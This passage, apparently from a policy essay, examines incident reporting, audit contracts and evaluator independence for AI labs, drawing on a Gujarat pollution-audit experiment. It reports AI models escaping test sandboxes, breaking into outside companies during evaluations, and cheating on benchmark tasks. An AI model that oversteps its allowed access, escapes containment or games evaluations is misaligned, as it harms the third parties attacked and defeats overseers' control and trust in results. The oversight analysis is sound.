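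The contract should have a separate clause that names the company responsible for notifying victims and sets a deadline. The US guidance recommends telling every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if it was not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people handling each victim's response.

The customer needs a right to inspect the evaluator's records. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns businesses that their contracts with AI suppliers might not mention cooperation with a forensic investigation. An evaluator with several competing clients has good reason to refuse one client access to shared logs. It could instead let an outside auditor read all the logs and give each client only the findings about its own runs.

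### What the companies have changed

On 31 August Anthropic published practices that it had asked every outside organisation to adopt when testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. The test environment should by default have no outside connection except to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Under close supervision, the model should first try to break out of the environment and report if it succeeds. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when their target is offline.

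The model's instructions should state what is in scope and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the network, so that the model doesn't reason from a false statement. A monitor given the scope should follow each run, and should stop it and alert a person if the model goes out of scope.

These measures would probably have prevented most of the summer's incidents, but they would not help much with an investigation afterwards.

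| Contract term | Nearest change announced | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration receipts | Anthropic wants the network verified before each evaluation. Irregular plans to document each test's setup with the customer | A dated record for every run |
| Check of past runs | Irregular plans to recheck its scenarios before each new run | A customer's right to have old runs traced |
| Evidence retention | Irregular wants rules for sharing transcripts agreed in advance | A minimum period for keeping them |
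| Incident notice | OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls | Coverage of a connection that was open by mistake |
| Audit rights | Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors | A published right to inspect an evaluator's systems |

The companies' private contracts may contain stronger terms. OpenAI's proposal, as reported by The Next Web, fits the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown software flaw. It fits Irregular's tests less well, because a model that uses an open connection arguably hasn't bypassed anything.

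In August Irregular also promised a white paper on best practices, including when a test should have internet access. It does not appear to have published one by early December. Governments have begun to fill the gap. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, covers tests with reduced safeguards and warns against relying only on instructions to the model. Britain's AISI reported on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it was resuming most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs evaluations.

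### State reporting laws in America

Contract terms protect only the companies that sign them, so victims and the public have a right to know only if a law requires a report. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the three laws define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

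The fourth category requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions but doubt that it meets the last.

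KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording they quote, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software vulnerabilities.

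The incidents at Irregular were even less likely to trigger a report. Nobody has reported an injury, the connection was already open, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. So a model could break into a company, download its users' data and delete records without its developer having a clear duty to tell the state. New York's law would not have applied to the summer's events because it takes effect in January 2027.

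Even a report under SB 53 might not have helped the victims. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but KQED notes that this is not the same as telling the public. Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Those details would not show an investigator who configured the network or who approved the test.

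California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. If such a law covered the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, the company may have had to warn its users, but Anthropic had no clear legal duty to warn the company. A victim that has not noticed a break-in cannot warn anyone until the developer or evaluator tells it.

### The European duty and the question of knowledge

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that exposed Europeans' personal data might count as such a breach, so the European duty could apply where the American ones do not. Whether it applied to the 2026 tests depends on who the victims were and on the disputed exemption for research.

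The Next Web observes that all these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. Anthropic did not know about the January break-in until August, so even a strict 15-day deadline would have run from August. A company that searches thoroughly may have more duties than one that never looks. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with laws that require a company to report what its risk assessments find but set no minimum standard for the assessments. For contracted tests, a law could require companies to keep network logs and check them after every test, so that they could not avoid reporting an incident by failing to look for it.

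### Whether the evaluator must report

The American state laws put the duty to report on developers so, like Article 55, they did not require Irregular to report the break-ins, although it learned of some of them before its clients did. Irregular may have had duties under its contracts or general data protection law. The US guidance on incidents addresses evaluators directly, but compliance is voluntary.

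A victim suing for negligence could still cite that guidance in court, and National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. The guidance also defines a *near-miss* as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one. An evaluator that found an open connection before any model used it could have reported that to the government as a near-miss, and other evaluators might then have checked their own networks.

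NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, but omits evaluators. Evaluators should have their own duty to report incidents, at least to the developer and any known victim within a few days. They might object that they are small firms and that two reports about one incident would cause confusion. A law could meet both objections by accepting a joint report and requiring only a short notice at first, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for developers, with details to follow once the incident is under control.

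## Who selects, pays and limits the auditor

Even an auditor with every log and transcript may go easy on a company that chose it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Auditors of company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets often work on these terms. Economists had studied the problem mostly in theory until four of them tested a remedy on polluting factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

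Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state pollution regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

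Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
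- A central fund paid the auditor, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

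The colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, auditors there had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading attracts less attention than a very low one would. Under the new system, false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors.

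About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cut back. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for large violations.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others. Higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take bribes as well, and back-checks alone would do little if factories could still give more work to auditors known to be lenient. The new system also did nothing about factories that ignored the audit requirement. In both groups, about three in ten factories filed no report.

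### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI companies also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that embarrasses one company may not be hired by the next. Parts of the Gujarat remedy would be easy to apply to AI testing. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, or check whether a test network was sealed.

Other findings would be much harder to back-check, because two honest AI evaluators may not get similar numbers, as two laboratories measuring the same chimney should. METR estimated the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called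 none of them robust. If a back-checker got a different number, that would not show that METR was wrong, let alone dishonest.

Back-checks also deter auditors best when each auditor files many reports. If every report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, while an auditor who falsifies two has a 36% chance. AI evaluators publish a few large reports a year, so a regulator would have to recheck a much bigger share of them to deter falsification equally well.

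Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. But only a handful of organisations can assess an advanced AI model, and they specialise in different things.

The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to be audited and a regulator with real powers received the results, whereas AI companies mostly invite their auditors. The experiment also did not test how to make industry pay for a central fund, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. An equivalent for AI would probably need a compulsory levy on developers, paid to a body that picked the evaluators.

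### What AI companies have agreed to

METR has taken part in most of the arrangements whose terms are public. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for analysing model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines models' internal workings.

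| Arrangement | Who chose and paid the auditor | Length and scope | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI invited METR, which takes no fees | One model, mainly its abilities | The model and its raw reasoning, a version without guardrails, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI invited them and paid no fee, but gave free model use worth about $400,000 | Six days on site, with seven agreed questions about the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
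| METR's investigation of the break-ins by Claude | Anthropic invited METR, which takes no fees | Eight weeks, extendable, on four incidents | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information | No report seems to have appeared by early December |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic invited METR, which takes no fees | Continuing, on risks, incidents and safety practices | Company hardware, offices and most of the tools that internal risk teams use | No approval needed, and redactions only in narrow categories |
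| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI chose Apollo | Four months, on four claims about whether models undermine human control | Selected models, code and training data, and staff on an approved list | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI chose Transluce | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site review of those tests | Transluce will report to both OpenAI and the public |

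OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will run two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### A veto that the company does not use

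METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA depended heavily on trust. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

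Anthropic's older terms were similar. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the three METR researchers changed no conclusions. This is good evidence about that review, but published reviews cannot show readers how many others a company has blocked. Knowing about the veto could also affect what an evaluator writes.

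METR described a related pressure in its account of the six days at OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It acknowledged that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. No fee was at stake, but the prospect of future access can influence a nonprofit much as repeat business influenced the auditors in Gujarat. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its admission is a strong argument for making access compulsory.

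### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how good the company's own investigation was, all of which a victim or a regulator would want to know. One critic complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of America's transport accident investigators.

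OpenAI also selected the evidence. For the first visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in early drafts that this set was incomplete. In response, OpenAI invited the team back and shared 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then took 100 random messages that the AI agents had sent one another, tried to find the transcript behind each, and concluded that it now had the great majority of the relevant activity. This was a sensible test for accidental gaps, but it would have been less useful for detecting deliberate ones because OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

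METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. OpenAI provided the model free and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for the speed of their work and for their reading tool, which was itself one of the models under investigation. Using a rival company's model would have avoided relying on a model under investigation, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts leave the company.

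OpenAI did more than it had to by extending a two-day visit to six days, giving METR unredacted transcripts and letting nine of its researchers answer questions while its own investigation was still going on. But each of these steps was OpenAI's decision. If it had refused to share the larger set, METR could only have published a weaker report and said why.

### Redactions and the reader

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact material, and METR had the right to say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that in November Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

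Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. It would help if a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, read the redacted evidence and published only whether it supports the conclusions.

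METR wrote that report under terms separate from those Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

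Permanent access gives a company less opportunity to prepare for evaluators than the visits to OpenAI did, because the evaluators are in the office every week. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Organisations on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator so far on the highest tier. A reader who learns that an "independent evaluator" has examined a Claude model therefore needs to know which tier the evaluator was on.

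### The staff an assessor may talk to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have employee-like access to the company. Critics say the November agreements provide much less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

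Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision therefore cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

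OpenAI also controls how Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it works badly for the most valuable tips, in which an employee describes something nobody wrote down.

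Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under. These disclosures help readers judge how much to discount the results, which the first readers of FrontierMath scores could not do.

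OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the list. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, because assessors need permission to speak to most staff and can investigate only four claims, limits that an ordinary job would not have.

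### Independence, staffing and cost

Before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it was too close to the company and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. In a field this small, a rule that strict might exclude many of the people who understand the models. A company could still require evaluators to declare such ties and keep those with the closest ties off the team. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic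 requires the six METR staff to keep their work separate even from that of METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

Relying on donations does not fully solve the problem either, because donors can also have ties to the audited company. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, received about $1.5 million on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. (Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, the source of Epoch AI's largest listed donation.) Nobody has shown that this connection affected a METR finding, and METR's reports have often been inconvenient for Anthropic. But a rule against fees from the audited company would not have covered it.

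Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, another of its evaluators, is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a commercial partnership since December 2025, in which Accenture helps its own clients adopt Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt that business. Apollo has a different kind of conflict because it will assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control, after working with OpenAI on earlier research into training methods meant to prevent this. That experience is an obvious reason to choose Apollo, but accountants try not to audit systems they helped to design.

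The number of staff is a more practical worry. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still do useful work if they chose their own samples and reported what they had not examined, so that a company could not present their silence about a subject as approval.

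Gyges is largely right about authority. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but no law requires it to keep giving METR access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot end its own supervision. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a damaging report, it would attract bad publicity, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but it would also stop the audit.

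These audits are also expensive. At OpenAI, model use cost about $400,000 over six days, not counting salaries. A small nonprofit could not easily pay this, so the audited company did. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better method, in which a central fund pays enough to cover proper work, so the expense does not justify letting the audited company control the budget.

### Three proposals for more reliable audits

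AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and openness about their work. Evaluators that adopt a common standard can refuse poor terms together, which is difficult for a small organisation to do alone. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose their funding would also have exposed the FrontierMath arrangement at launch, because Epoch knew who its client was.

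A voluntary standard has less effect on a sponsor that wants to stay hidden, because it can hire an evaluator that has not adopted the standard or give the money through a donor that the evaluator has no reason to suspect. The standard helps mainly by making the silence of evaluators that have not adopted it noticeable.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, deals more directly with companies that may not be honest. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from audits that examine particular systems for a limited time to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The six days at OpenAI were much closer to the first level. METR had to rely on OpenAI for nearly all its data, so a company determined to hide something would have had many chances to do so.

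The higher levels would work better against a conflicted or deceptive sponsor, but an auditor would need intrusive access for a long time, so companies are least likely to accept these levels voluntarily. The framework concerns developers' safety and security practices, so a company could pass the strictest audit of its models while secretly paying for a campaign about how to regulate them.

Under the third proposal, a government would license private bodies, called *independent verification organisations*, to check whether AI companies meet safety goals. The nonprofit Fathom is one of its main supporters. In some versions, a developer that passes gains legal protection. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Supporters expect private bodies to adapt faster than a government agency and to attract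 experts an agency could not afford.

Gujarat's experience shows a risk of this model. Its auditors needed licences, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their certification, but factories chose and paid them, and false reports were common. Legal protection would make a lenient verifier more attractive, because its certificate could save a company a great deal in court. The government could reduce that risk by assigning verifiers itself and paying others to repeat a sample of their work. If it only issues licences, a sponsor with a conflict of interest will still be able to look for a lenient verifier.

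### Contractors and advocacy campaigns

The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have described covers their own staff, models and records. METR can ask Anthropic's employees what they agreed with Irregular and read Anthropic's copies of the transcripts, but it would need Irregular's consent, or a clause in Irregular's contract, to inspect that firm's network logs. Several AI companies have also signed a White House accord that commits them to independent evaluation, but none of the signatories UA.News names (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) is a testing contractor.

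AI companies could themselves get contractors to admit an auditor by refusing to lend an unreleased model to any contractor that will not. One auditor shared by all of a contractor's clients would be enough.

Audits are even less likely to cover data vendors. The published scopes are about how models behave and how companies monitor them, so an assessor has no particular reason to ask whether a freelancer on Outlier knew who the client was or had somewhere to report a dangerous answer. An assessor might notice a problem by chance if they read the freelancers' instructions while reviewing training data.

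None of the arrangements covers influence work. An auditor of that work would need a list of the advocacy groups, agencies and political committees that a company pays, the contracts, and copies of what these groups sent out, but would not need to understand AI. The auditor would also have to ask about executives' own donations, which do not appear in the company's accounts.

It could then borrow the back-check from Gujarat. The auditor would choose a random fifth of the organisations that a campaign had approached and ask each who they thought was behind the request. If someone had done this in February with the child-safety groups on the coalition's mailing list, several would probably have named Common Sense Media, whose name was in the emails, and few would have named OpenAI.
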